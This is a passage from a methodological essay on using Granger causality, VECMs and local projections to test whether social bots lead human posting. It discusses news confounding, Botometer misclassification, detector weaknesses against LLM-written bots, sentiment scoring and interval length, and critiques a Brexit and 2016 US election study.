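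Differencing also creates a pattern in the noise, since an error that raises one change lowers the next. Granger and Newbold simulated random walks with added independent noise, which resemble sentiment series, and found that the false alarm rate after differencing was still about 10%, twice what it should be. Adding lags usually corrects this. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would always work, and recommended modeling both the levels and the changes and interpreting the results together.

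Detrending subtracts a fitted line from the series. This is right when the series rises at a steady rate and returns to that path after each disturbance, as tweet counts might if the platform were gaining users every month. It is wrong for a random walk, which has no path to return to and still wanders after the subtraction, though less visibly. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988) derived what happens when researchers fit a time trend to a random walk, and found that standard F-tests do not adequately distinguish a trend from a random walk.

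Detrending has another drawback for the Granger test, which relies on comparing the past with the future. A line fitted to the whole sample adds a little information about later posts to earlier values, so the detrended tone for 1 June depends partly on what people posted on 30 June.

### Daily and weekly cycles

A daily cycle isn't a unit root, because it returns to the same place every day, but it can still make one series falsely appear to drive the other. Suppose bots on a timetable start posting at seven every morning and people start at eight. Past bot volume then improves the forecast of human posting, even though people would have started at eight without the bots. Just before eight, people's own recent posting gives little sign of the coming rise, while the bots' posting indicates the time of day.

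The usual remedy is to give each hour of the week its own average, with 168 dummy variables (24 hours × 7 days). Each dummy equals one during its own hour and zero otherwise. The test then depends on whether unusually high bot activity for, say, a Tuesday morning precedes human activity that is also unusually high for its hour of the week. Gorodnichenko and colleagues do this for Brexit and US election tweets, and also give every day of the campaign its own average.

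Hour-of-week dummies need many weeks of data. With only one week, each dummy is the average of a single hour, so the model removes every change slower than an hour, including any real influence that takes an afternoon to build. With two weeks, one event can distort the averages. Suppose a televised debate draws 900 human tweets at nine on one Tuesday evening, and the same hour on the other Tuesday has 100. The average is 500, so the debate appears as 400 above normal and the quiet evening as 400 below. If the debate also increased bot activity, both series show a false drop on the quiet evening. The two months of Brexit tweets contain each hour of the week eight or nine times, so a single event distorts the averages much less.

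### The vector error correction model

When two series are cointegrated, differencing discards the relationship between their levels, and a VAR in differences is the wrong model. The vector error correction model, or VECM, keeps it:

ΔHₜ = a₁ + α₁(Hₜ₋₁ − βBₜ₋₁) + c₁ΔHₜ₋₁ + d₁ΔBₜ₋₁ + error

ΔBₜ = a₂ + α₂(Hₜ₋₁ − βBₜ₋₁) + c₂ΔHₜ₋₁ + d₂ΔBₜ₋₁ + error

The term in brackets is the gap between human volume and its usual multiple of bot volume, and the α coefficients measure how strongly each side responds to that gap. Suppose β = 2, α₁ = −0.1 and α₂ = 0.05, and that people posted 300 times and bots 120 times in the last interval. The gap is then 300 − 240 = 60. Leaving the other terms aside, human posts fall by 6 to 294 and bot posts rise by 3 to 123, so the gap shrinks to 294 − 246 = 48, and it continues to shrink by a fifth in each interval.

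The α coefficients measure how much each group adjusts to the gap. If α₁ were zero, people would not respond to the gap and only the bots would adjust, so humans would lead in the long run. Past bot activity can help predict human posting through either d₁ or α₁, so a study that tests only one of them can miss a lead that runs through the other.

The model is valid only if the series are in fact cointegrated. With two series, Clarke and Mirza's general scheme has three cases:

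- Rank 2: both series are stationary, and an ordinary VAR in levels is right.
- Rank 1: the series wander together, and the VECM is right.
- Rank 0: the series wander separately, and a VAR in differences is right.

Li and colleagues used a VECM for the Extinction Rebellion tweets, partly because it does not require stationary data. Their tests suggested that the series were non-stationary and their first differences stationary, and they took this to satisfy the model's requirements. Two unrelated random walks would pass the same check. A VECM for two series needs a cointegration rank of one, and their article does not report the rank.

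If the true rank is zero, the two series have no stable gap, β is arbitrary, and the bracketed term wanders as the series themselves do. Fitting a VECM then builds a spurious regression into the model. The true rank could also be two, particularly for tone, because sentiment scores are bounded between −1 and +1 and cannot wander indefinitely. In a sample a few hours long, however, a flare-up that rises and fades within one evening can look like a random walk.

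Researchers usually test for the cointegration rank first and use the result to choose the model for the Granger test. In Clarke and Mirza's simulations, this routine sometimes found causality far too often when there was none, because a mistake in the first test carries over into the second.

### The Toda-Yamamoto method

Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, avoid that choice by adding extra lags and leaving them out of the test. The researcher chooses the number of lags, k, in the usual way, then finds d, the number of times the most unstable series needs differencing to become stationary, which is usually one. The researcher then fits a VAR with k + d lags to the undifferenced data and tests only the first k. With five-minute data, a half-hour history and d = 1, this means fitting seven lags of each series and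 testing the first six.

The trick is easiest to see with one tested lag and one extra. The bot terms in the equation for human tone are b₁Bₜ₋₁ + b₂Bₜ₋₂, which equals:

b₁(Bₜ₋₁ − Bₜ₋₂) + (b₁ + b₂)Bₜ₋₂

The tested coefficient, b₁, now multiplies a difference, which is stationary even if bot activity wanders. The standard tables therefore apply to b₁, and the wandering part stays with an untested coefficient. Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, use the same rearrangement to show that the method also works when the average of the predicting series suddenly shifts. This helps with bot networks that someone switches on or off, but the result does not cover such shifts in the series being predicted.

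Giles demonstrates the method on monthly world prices of Arabica and Robusta coffee. Both series wander, so d is one. The information criteria suggested three lags, but he needed six to remove the correlation between errors over time, so he fitted seven lags (six plus d) and tested the first six. Past Arabica prices helped to predict Robusta prices, with a p-value just above 5%, and he found no evidence of the reverse. The series also appeared to be cointegrated, which provided a cross-check because cointegrated series must have Granger causality in at least one direction. Finding none would have been a contradiction, perhaps caused by too small a sample.

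The main drawback of the extra lag is lower statistical power, the chance of detecting a real lead, though Clarke and Mirza found that the loss was often small. Estima objects more fundamentally, calling the method "simply bad statistics" because a true Granger test has to cover every lag in the model. If the model has seven lags and the test covers only the first six, it will miss an effect of bots on people that appears only at the seventh. If six lags are enough, the true seventh coefficient is zero and the test omits nothing, so the objection is a reason to choose a generous k. For two-way studies of bots and people, where nobody can be sure whether a few days of tone or volume have a unit root, the Toda-Yamamoto test seems a better default than a VECM. It doesn't estimate the long-run relationship, so a researcher who wants to know how the two series adjust to each other still needs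 a VECM.

These methods only deal with the shape of the series. Suppose public interest in a war wanders for months, and bots and people each follow it without affecting each other. Their posting volumes are then cointegrated. Cointegrated series must show Granger causality in at least one direction, so in a large enough sample one will always appear to lead the other.

### A worked example of shared news

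The same thing happens without any wandering at all, as in the earlier example of unrecorded news that reaches bots at once and people one interval later, while neither group affects the other. With N for the news, which is random in each interval, the two series are:

Bₜ = Nₜ + noise

Hₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + noise

The news and both noise terms have a variance of 1, so B and H each have a variance of 2.

A researcher who has only the two series regresses human activity on bot activity one interval earlier. The two share the news term, so their covariance is 1, and the slope is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. R-squared, the share of variation explained, is 0.25. With 288 five-minute intervals and one lag of each series, F is about 95, far above the significance threshold of 3.9. (F was about 15 for the same situation in the previous section because that model had six lags, five of them useless here.) The reverse test finds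 nothing, since bots react to current news, which no past human post could reflect. Together, the tests wrongly suggest that bots drive humans, when both are responding to the same news.

Adding the news itself, Nₜ₋₁, to the model solves the problem, because past bot activity then adds no predictive information and its slope falls to zero. In practice, researchers have only a rough measure of news. Suppose this measure is the true news plus noise, again with a variance of 1, so that half of the measure's variance comes from the news. The slope on past bot activity then falls only to one-third, with an F of about 35. Bot activity and the news measure are equally noisy readings of the same news, so the regression gives them equal slopes.

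| News measure in the model | Slope on past bot activity | F with one day of data | F with ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | about 95 | about 960 |
| Half real news, half noise | 0.33 | about 35 | about 360 |
| 80% real news | 0.17 | about 8 | about 80 |
| Perfect | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |

Even a measure that is 80% accurate leaves a significant false lead after one day, and more data makes it more convincing. Combining several rough measures shrinks it only slowly. With three measures, each half noise and with independent errors, the slope on bot activity is still one-fifth.

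The false lead arises entirely because bots react one interval sooner than people. If people reacted first, humans would appear to lead by the same margin. Software can react to a headline in seconds, so this error will usually make bots appear to lead, but humans would appear to lead a bot network whose operators update its messages once a day.

The measure's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a news feed records every story accurately but lists each one two intervals after it breaks. By then both groups have reacted, so the slope on bot activity stays at 0.5.

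If adding a news control barely changes the results, that is only weak evidence that news was not the explanation, though researchers often draw that conclusion. In the example, news accounts for the whole slope, but controlling for a measure that is only 10% real news would move it from 0.50 to 0.47. An unchanged result is reassuring only if the control is known to be good, for example because it strongly predicts human posting by itself.

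### How studies control for news

One way to control for news is to count stories. Gorodnichenko and colleagues counted the stories published every ten minutes in the feeds of 50 American and six British outlets, using keywords such as "Clinton" or "Brexit" in the title or summary. Controlling for these counts hardly changed their results. They included stories from the same ten minutes as the human tweets, which allows for some delay in publishing. But a count gives a minor update the same weight as a resignation, and one event can produce dozens of stories over several hours as outlets follow each other. The count also misses what people learn from live television, as well as relevant stories that don't use the keywords, such as a report on immigration figures during the referendum campaign.

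Some events unrelated to the subject still move one of the series. On 11 June 2016, England and Wales both played in the European football championship, and human tweets about Brexit fell sharply during the matches while bot tweets hardly changed. A count of Brexit news stories would not capture this drop. The matches add swings to the human series that the model cannot explain, though they would not by themselves make bots appear to lead humans, since only the humans reacted.

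Li and colleagues controlled for the number of Twitter retweets of 11 news organisations, including the BBC, the *Guardian* and CNN. This measures attention better than a count of stories does, since a story that nobody cares about gets few retweets. However, bots and people make those retweets, so the control partly measures the activity the study is trying to explain. If bots push people into sharing a *Guardian* story, controlling for shares of the *Guardian* removes some of the bots' real influence. The estimate of that influence can therefore be too low or too high. Retweets also take time to build up, and during a street protest the participants may post before any newsroom does. Li and colleagues describe the bots as reacting to news peaks, as in the worked example.

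Day dummies, which give each day its own average, remove anything that raises or lowers a series for a whole day, such as the vote. They need no news data, so they work regardless of how a story is worded. They do not adjust for the order of events within a day. In the worked example, fresh news arrives every five minutes, so day dummies would leave the slope at almost exactly 0.5. Hour-of-week dummies control for scheduled news, such as an evening bulletin, but not for surprises. A study that uses daily data cannot use day dummies, because they would absorb every observation.

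News that breaks on the platform itself, such as a witness's video or a politician's post, is the hardest to control for. Gorodnichenko and colleagues' rules did not class Donald Trump's account as a bot, so a post from it would count as one human tweet. If thousands of accounts then responded, and the bots among them were quicker, the data would show a surge in bot activity followed by a surge in human activity. The post that caused both would barely show in the counts. Newspaper stories about it would appear later, so controlling for them would not remove the false impression that bots drove the human surge.

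## Mislabelled accounts, sentiment scores and time intervals

Even with perfect controls for trends and news, a researcher can get the direction of influence wrong if the bot series includes human accounts or the sentiment scores don't measure sentiment. Software labels the accounts and scores the posts, and its errors can make one series appear to lead the other or hide a real lead.

### How often Botometer is wrong

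Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer every day for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. Just under half were easy cases, either members of the US Congress and the German parliament or self-declared bots. The rest came from a hand-labelled set that Botometer's makers had used to train it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots, Botometer's assumed share for Twitter.

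| Accounts tested | Cut-off | Share of labelled "bots" that were bots | Share of all bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All | CAP of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and bots | CAP of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

Botometer's makers report much better figures. Version 4, released after the test, reached an AUC of 0.99, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An older version had scored 0.94 in its makers' tests, but version 3 scored only 0.85 on these accounts. AUC also doesn't reflect how rare bots are, so even with a fairly good AUC of 0.85, a "bot" group can be 41% human.

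The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians were above the 0.76 cut-off on some days and below it on others. A study that scores each account once would therefore get a somewhat different bot series if it ran the tool a week later. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial on the tool, warns that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. Weighting each post by its account's score, as one study of the Ukraine war did, removes the need for a cut-off but does not correct errors in the scores.

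### When the "bots" are people

Among 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, the 0.76 cut-off would label about 51 as bots, and 21 of those would be people. The other 949 accounts would make up the "human" series, and 120 of them would be bots.

The effect on the series depends on how much the mislabelled accounts post. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had scored as bots and found that most had hardly tweeted in the period, so they would have added almost nothing to a bot series. But if the 21 people are campaigners who post 30 times a day, and the 30 real bots post ten times a day, people write two-thirds of the "bot" posts. If the people post only once a day, they write 7%. Published error rates are calculated per account, so a researcher can't tell from them which case applies.

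A two-way test can find feedback between bots and humans even when there are no bots. Suppose a crowd's shared mood drifts, with nine-tenths of it carrying over from one five-minute interval to the next. Half the crowd is labelled as bots, and each half's average tone is the shared mood plus noise that varies as much as the mood does. With one lag, the past tone of the "bots" reduces the unexplained variation in the tone of the "humans" by 8.5%, and F over a single day is about 26. With six lags the reduction is about 5%, which is still enough to pass the usual threshold. The reverse test gives the same numbers, so the two halves appear to influence each other. This happens because two noisy readings of a mood forecast it better than one.

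Mislabelling alone can produce a one-way result if the people mistaken for bots react faster than everyone else. Campaigners and journalists tend to see news first. Because they also post about it constantly, they are the people a detector is most likely to mistake for bots. A finding that bots lead humans would then mean that keen people post before casual ones.

Missed bots distort the result too. If Botometer catches a fifth of a network that posts on one schedule, the caught bots can predict the "human" series simply because the other four-fifths are in it. Missed bots can also hide a real influence. The past of the "human" series already includes much of the bots' activity, so adding the bot series improves the forecast less than it should.

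### Labels based on heavy posting

Bot detectors rely on posting rates because bots post more on average. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) analysed 2,432 hand-labelled accounts and found that bots averaged 26 posts a day and people averaged five. But posting rates varied so widely within both groups that the gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many people post more than many bots.

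Mislabelling is worst during major events. One of the rules that Gorodnichenko and colleagues used for the Brexit tweets flags as a bot any account that reaches ten tweets in a day. If 10,000 people each average four tweets a day on the subject, with random variation around that average, the rule flags about 80 of them on an ordinary day. On the night of a vote, when they average 12, it flags about 7,600. Measured bot activity then rises sharply as human interest peaks, even though all the accounts belong to humans.

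Gorodnichenko and colleagues' more-than-half-of-days condition keeps someone who tweeted about Brexit on fifty days, but heavily on only one, from being mislabelled as a bot. It can still mislabel someone who tweeted a dozen times on both 23 and 24 June and never again. A referendum draws in many people like that.

Labelling accounts by their total posts for the day also lets later posts affect how earlier ones are classified. A person who tweets three times at breakfast and nine times during an evening debate is counted as a bot from breakfast onwards. The morning bot series is therefore higher on days with busy evenings, and it will seem to predict the evening's human posts.

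Asking people to spot bots brings back some of the same bias. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots*, analysed over a million checks that the public ran on Botometer. The checked accounts appeared in a 1% sample of tweets on 24% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 17% of randomly chosen other days. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) proposes testing detectors against genuine users who post as often as bots do. Standard benchmarks pick users at random, which makes detectors look more accurate than they are.

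### After X closed its data

Botometer worked by downloading an account's recent tweets, so it depended on Twitter's free access. Yang and colleagues report that researchers cancelled or suspended many projects after Twitter ended that access in 2023. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that the basic paid tier offered 15,000 tweets a month for $200. At that rate, collecting the 11 million tweets that Cinelli and colleagues used for the 2019 British election would take 61 years.

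Elmas found that public checks on Botometer fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. Its successor, Botometer X, mainly looks up old scores, which are based on data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana University group that runs it. Researchers can still get a new score by supplying an account's data, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, but the data is hard to get. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) says that nobody can properly check a detector's accuracy on X without current data.

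Access may improve in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data, and gave X six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU's advisory board had judged the plan insufficient.

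Researchers with access to platform data can still get an incomplete series. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared what users saw on Instagram and TikTok during two elections with what the platforms' research interfaces returned. Instagram's minimum follower count excluded 49% of the posts users had seen. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, with about double that rate for political posts.

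Missing posts are a bigger problem for timing tests than for most research, because platforms and users don't delete posts at random. Li and colleagues collected their protest tweets after the protests and warn that bots were more likely than people to have disappeared by then. Twitter had already suspended one active bot that Extinction Rebellion supporters ran. If platforms mostly remove the bots that post most at the peak, the remaining data understate bot activity at that point and no longer show any lead the bots had.

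### Accounts that language models write

Large language models remove many of the clumsy phrases and repeated templates that gave bots away. Katyal measured how much this kind of change could weaken detection. The AUC of a text-only classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785 after a program gave the bots' posts human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions, and toned down their capitals and punctuation. When Katyal instead moved the measured text features directly towards human values, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

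A second classifier, which used account age, follower counts and similar history, stayed at about 0.98. This offers limited reassurance, because the result follows from the test's design (editing posts can't change an account's age) and operators can buy old accounts. The editing followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, which would also change vocabulary and phrasing, so 0.785 probably overstates how well the text classifier would do against posts rewritten by one. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, 2026) likewise describes notable drops in the accuracy of leading detectors on bots run by language models.

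People also struggle to identify bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 80 bots, which had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding detection. The 86 people who took an active part reported the accounts they suspected. Their F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of bots caught, was about 0.45 out of 1. The group was small, but Ng and Carley also cite research in which security students did about as well as random guessing.

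Most two-way studies use tweets from before 2023, so this problem affects them little. In newer data, sophisticated bots will tend to end up in the human series and crude ones in the bot series. A finding that humans lead bots could then mean that sophisticated bots lead crude ones.

### From single accounts to groups

If each account looks human by itself, researchers can look for accounts that act alike. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, link two accounts whenever both share the same hashtag, retweet, mention or web link. Each shared item adds this much to the strength of the link:

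e^(−βΔt) ÷ (n − 1)

Here Δt is the time between the two posts, n is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β controls how fast the evidence weakens as the gap grows. With β at 0.5 per minute, two accounts that post a hashtag one minute apart get 0.15 if only five accounts ever used it, and 0.0006 if a thousand did. The method keeps hashtags, retweets, mentions and URLs in separate layers, each with its own β, and then looks for groups of accounts with strong links across the layers.

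Iannucci and colleagues compared this method with others on 26 labelled campaigns, for a total of 20 methods counting variants separately. Theirs had the best average rank, 3.12, on a measure of how many members of the detected groups belonged to a campaign. Its groups are very pure but incomplete. In a Spanish campaign and an Egyptian one, every account in its best group belonged to the campaign, but those groups held 43% of the Spanish accounts and only 4% of the Egyptian ones.

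For a two-way test, this gives a clean series of coordinated accounts and a "human" series that still contains most of the operation. It also shares a problem with activity rules, because thousands of strangers can look coordinated when they share the same link within minutes of breaking news. Dividing by n − 1 helps with very popular items, but less with a local story that forty people share at once. Iannucci and colleagues accept that large events can produce such coordination, and that an analyst has to judge which groups are malicious.

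### Tone scores

Word-list tools such as VADER miss sarcasm, so they can score "Brilliant, another hospital closed" as positive. They also don't measure stance, meaning which side a writer is on. Both sides of a dispute use hostile words, so a fall in average tone can't show which side, if either, is gaining.

Constant errors don't affect the results, because the model's constant absorbs them. If a tenth of posts are sarcastic at all hours, for example, the average score shifts by a fixed amount. But sarcasm comes in bursts, typically after a politician's gaffe, and the measured sentiment can then rise while the actual mood worsens.

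Language models can rate sarcasm and stance separately from tone. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, scored about 623,000 Reddit posts and comments on three volatile shares with both VADER and a Google language model. The language model scored emotion separately from whether the writer favoured buying or selling, because people furious with short sellers may be keen to buy. Average VADER tone had almost no relation to share returns up to five days before or after. An index built from the language model's scores was strongly related to same-day returns for the cinema company AMC, and the relation reversed the next day.

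Changing the scorer changed the lead-lag result for the same posts. It isn't clear that the language model was more accurate, because its plain buy-or-sell score predicted next-day returns no better than VADER did. Only the combined index did better, and it also gave more weight to posts that other users had voted up. The researchers told the model in its prompt that insults and profanity often signal optimism on this forum, so some of its apparent skill came from them. They had no human-labelled posts to check either scorer against.

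Noise in the scores can also produce a direction. Go back to the crowd with one shared mood and no influence between its halves, and suppose that one half's tone is measured more precisely than the other's. With one lag, the unexplained variation falls as follows:

| Noise in "bot" tone (mood = 1) | Noise in human tone | Fall when "bots" predict humans | Fall when humans predict "bots" |
|---|---|---|---|
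| 1 | 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 17% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

The group with the less noisy sentiment series appears to lead. An average over 900 posts has a tenth of the noise variance of an average over 90, so the busier group is more likely to appear to lead, whatever its influence. Bots may also be easier to score. Ng and Carley found that bots favour features that are simple to automate, such as hashtags and positive words, while people write more replies that make sense only in a conversation. A researcher could check by hand-scoring separate samples of each group's posts from quiet and busy hours.

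### Interval length

Suppose people respond to bots after ten minutes. In five-minute data, the response appears two intervals later, where a Granger test can detect it. In hourly data, if the bots' posts are spread evenly, 83% of the responses fall in the same hour as the post that caused them. In daily data, over 99% fall on the same day. A Granger test on hourly or daily data therefore misses most of the influence, which appears instead as correlation within the same interval.

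Long intervals can also make a one-way process look mutual. Suppose bots ignore people completely, and nine-tenths of any unusual bot activity carries over to the next ten minutes. Human posting copies the bots ten minutes late, and random noise makes up a fifth of its variation. In ten-minute data, past human posting adds nothing to the forecast of bot activity. In hourly totals, the past hour's human posting cuts the unexplained variation in bot activity by about 7%. With one week of data, this gives an F-statistic of about 12, far above the significance threshold of 3.9. Past bot activity still cuts the unexplained variation in human posting by about 28%, so the test wrongly finds influence in both directions.

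The human total helps predict the bots' next hour because it is a delayed copy of what the bots did, from ten minutes before the hour began until ten minutes before it ended. If the bots' own total is unusually high compared with the human one, bot activity was probably rising during the hour and will start the next hour high. The bot total alone doesn't show this trend because it averages over the whole hour.

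Where time intervals begin and end can also reverse the apparent order of events. Kilian and Kleffmann grouped posts by calendar day, while each day's share return runs from one market close to the next. So if the price jumps after the close and someone posts about it at eight that evening, the post counts as coming before the return that includes the jump. For this reason, they warn against reading their next-day results as real forecasts.

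Researchers who have timestamps can run the test with several interval lengths. If bots lead humans by ten minutes, the lead should be clearest in five- or ten-minute data, and the apparent effect of humans on bots should shrink as the intervals get shorter. Feedback that appears only in hourly or daily totals may be caused by the aggregation.

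## Ten-minute data from Brexit and the 2016 US election

Ten-minute intervals avoid most of the problems with hourly and daily totals. Gorodnichenko and colleagues used them to estimate that, among Brexit supporters, about two human posts follow each bot post. This estimate covers posts within the same ten minutes, so it depends on an assumption about whether bots or humans posted first.

### The tweets and the accounts

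The tweets came from Twitter's live feed and covered about 30 days either side of each vote. The raw data held 28.6 million tweets containing "Brexit" and 181.6 million containing words such as "Trump", "Clinton" or "Election2016". The final sample included only English tweets that took a side, based on keyword lists. A tweet counted as pro-Leave if it had a word such as "leave" or "takecontrol" and nothing from the Remain list, which included "remain" and "strongerin". This left about 2.7 million tweets on Brexit and 7.2 million on the US election.

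The lists misclassify some tweets. One of the article's examples contains "europe cannot remain the same", which would count as support for Remain. Such errors mix the two camps, so they are more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.

To label bots, the researchers used the activity rules described earlier, which flag heavy posters. The shares stated in the text do not match the counts in the article's summary tables:

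| | Brexit | US election |
|---|---|---|
| Bots as share of accounts, as stated | 0.24% | 0.2% |
| Bots as share of accounts, from the counts | 0.14% (850 accounts) | 0.2% (1,754 accounts) |
| Bots' share of tweets, as stated | 12.4% | 8% |
| Bots' share of tweets, from the counts | 7.8% | 10.2% |

The stated shares may refer to a different subset of the tweets. By either set of figures, a very small group of accounts wrote roughly a tenth of the partisan tweets.

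The rules agreed with Botometer on 90% of the Brexit accounts. But they classed at most 0.24% of accounts as bots, so nearly all the disagreement must come from accounts that Botometer called bots and the rules called human, about 40 for every bot the rules found. A second check of the labels is more convincing. When the researchers looked the accounts up later, half of the bots had closed or been removed by Twitter, compared with about 20% of the humans in random samples.

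Some of the remaining bots may be people. One account that the article gives as an example of a bot posted 38 of the listed tweets on 24 May 2016, and 35 of them were retweets. It also replied to someone about Nigel Farage's salary and retweeted a message that another user had addressed to it. This looks like the behaviour of a keen Leave supporter, though Twitter later suspended the account.

### Local projections

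Local projections, which the economist Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005, replace the repeated one-step forecasts of a VAR with a separate regression for each step ahead. Here the first regression predicts human posting in the current ten minutes, the next predicts it ten minutes later, and so on up to four hours. For human supporters of one side, each has this form:

ln Hₜ₊ₕ = α₀ ln Bₜ + α₁ ln Bₜ₋₁ + … + α₂₄ ln Bₜ₋₂₄
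+ the same 25 terms for the other side's bots
+ 24 past values of human posting for each side
+ day effect + hour-of-week effect + error

H and B are the numbers of tweets by humans and bots on that side, and h is the number of steps ahead. The 24 lags cover the previous four hours. The day and hour-of-week effects are the dummies described earlier, which leave only whether bots and people were busier than usual for that moment.

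In the regression for h = 3, the key coefficient, α₀, measures how much more active people are half an hour after an unusual burst of bot posts. Plotting α₀ for every h gives the impulse response.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, explain that local projections and VARs estimate the same quantity. Local projections have little bias but a lot of noise, while VARs with few lags have less noise but more bias. Two months of ten-minute data contain 8,784 intervals, so accepting more noise to reduce bias seems reasonable.

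### From percentages to posts

Because both sides of the equation are in logarithms, α₀ is an elasticity, the percentage change in human posts that goes with a 1% change in bot posts. Gorodnichenko and colleagues multiply α₀ by the average ratio of human posts to bot posts to get a "multiplier", the number of extra human posts per extra bot post.

In the Brexit data, with both camps combined, an average ten-minute interval had about 20 bot posts and 239 human posts, or nearly 12 human posts for each bot post. A multiplier of two, meaning two extra human posts for each extra bot post, therefore corresponds to an elasticity of only about 0.17. If bots post 10% more than usual (two extra posts), people post 1.7% more (four extra posts).

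The multiplier therefore depends on how many bots the rules catch. If the rules missed half of the bots' posts and the elasticity stayed the same, the multiplier would be about twice as large. It is also a poor guide to how much of the conversation bots account for, since an effect of two posts per bot post may change the total very little.

### What followed a bot post

One extra post by a pro-Leave bot was associated with close to two extra posts by pro-Leave humans within the same ten minutes. On the Remain side, the figure was about 0.7. Remain supporters hardly reacted to Leave bots, and Leave supporters reacted weakly to Remain bots. After two to four hours, Leave supporters responded about equally to bots from both sides. In the US data, Trump supporters likewise responded mainly to pro-Trump bots, and Clinton supporters mainly to pro-Clinton ones.

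"Posts" here include retweets, so two extra human posts could be two people writing their own tweets about the referendum or two people retweeting what the bot had just posted.

The researchers also compared how bots' and humans' posts affected the other camp, and found that bots' multipliers were at least as large as humans'. This is partly because human posts outnumber bot posts by about 12 to 1, so the same elasticity gives bots a much larger multiplier per post. If shared news produces a small false elasticity for both bots and humans, the bots' multiplier will look much larger.

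To study tone, the researchers split each group's tweets into positive, neutral and negative and estimated the responses again. Negative bot posts generally went with negative human posts, and positive with positive. This is the study's main evidence on sentiment, but retweets weaken it considerably. A retweet repeats the original's words, so it gets the same score. Retweets make up 63% of the Brexit sample and 72% of the US one, so tones would match even if nobody's mood changed.

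Some of the scores are odd. A tweet urging people to "JAIL THE CLINTON MAFIA lol" scored +0.35, presumably because of the "lol". The researchers found a 47% correlation between TextBlob's scores and those from a word list built for social media.

They also looked for persuasion. Among people who had written at least 20 original tweets, they searched for those who posted an original tweet for one side, then retweeted a bot from the other side, then posted an original tweet for that other side. About 10% of the 5,325 people in the Brexit group and about 6% of the 14,124 in the US group did this at least once. Without a comparison to people who retweeted a human from the other side, or who retweeted nobody, it isn't clear that the bots played any part. Keyword errors would also produce some of these apparent switches.

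### Whether bots react within ten minutes

The regression includes bot activity from the current ten-minute interval and earlier ones, but human activity only from earlier ones. When bots and people are both unusually active in the same interval, the model therefore attributes the whole link to the bots. This is the "bots first" order from the VAR example, and local projections do not avoid the choice. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021) proved in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses* that the two methods estimate the same responses when the lags are unrestricted, and that researchers can impose the same ordering assumptions in either. Gorodnichenko and colleagues describe their approach as causality in Granger's sense, but Granger's test uses only past values, and their largest estimate comes from the current interval.

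Even if bots had no effect on people, a modest reaction by bots to human posting could produce that estimate. Suppose bots post 2% more when people post 10% more than expected in the same ten minutes, and the random part of bot activity varies as much, in percentage terms, as unexpected human activity does. Regressing human posting on bot posting then gives an elasticity of 0.2 ÷ 1.04, or 0.19, and a multiplier of about 2.3. If the random part of bot activity has four times that variance, which is plausible for a small series, the false multiplier falls to about 0.6.

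The first evidence offered for the assumption is about retweets. For every ten original tweets that humans posted on Brexit, there were 40 retweets by other humans and two by bots within ten minutes. The count covers only tweets that got more than five retweets. The researchers conclude that people have little if any effect on bots.

I think this compares the wrong things.

The two bot retweets came from a pool of 850 bots and the 40 human ones from nearly 587,000 humans, so a bot account was about 35 times as likely to retweet as a human account. The assumption depends on how much of the bots' own activity responds to people, and that share seems to be large. In their 2018 working paper, Gorodnichenko and colleagues found that bots made 5% to 10% of the retweets of human posts. If 1.2 million of the 1.43 million retweets in the Brexit sample copied human posts, 5% of them would be 60,000,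 a third of everything the bots posted. Bots also retweet most in the first ten minutes, when the model assumes they do not react.

The second piece of evidence is the football on 11 June 2016, when only the human tweets dropped. This is a better test because something other than politics changed human posting, but it is still weak. Bots averaged about 120 partisan posts an hour over the two months. If human posting halved and bots reacted as in the example above, bot posts would fall by about 13%, or 16 an hour. Random variation alone would move an hourly count of that size by about 11, so a chart of one afternoon and evening could easily hide the reaction.

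The match times are also doubtful. The article lists England against Russia at 14:00 and Wales against Slovakia at 20:00, but BBC live coverage (2016) lists Albania against Switzerland at 14:00, Wales at 17:00 and England at 20:00. The afternoon dip therefore fell during a match that involved neither team.

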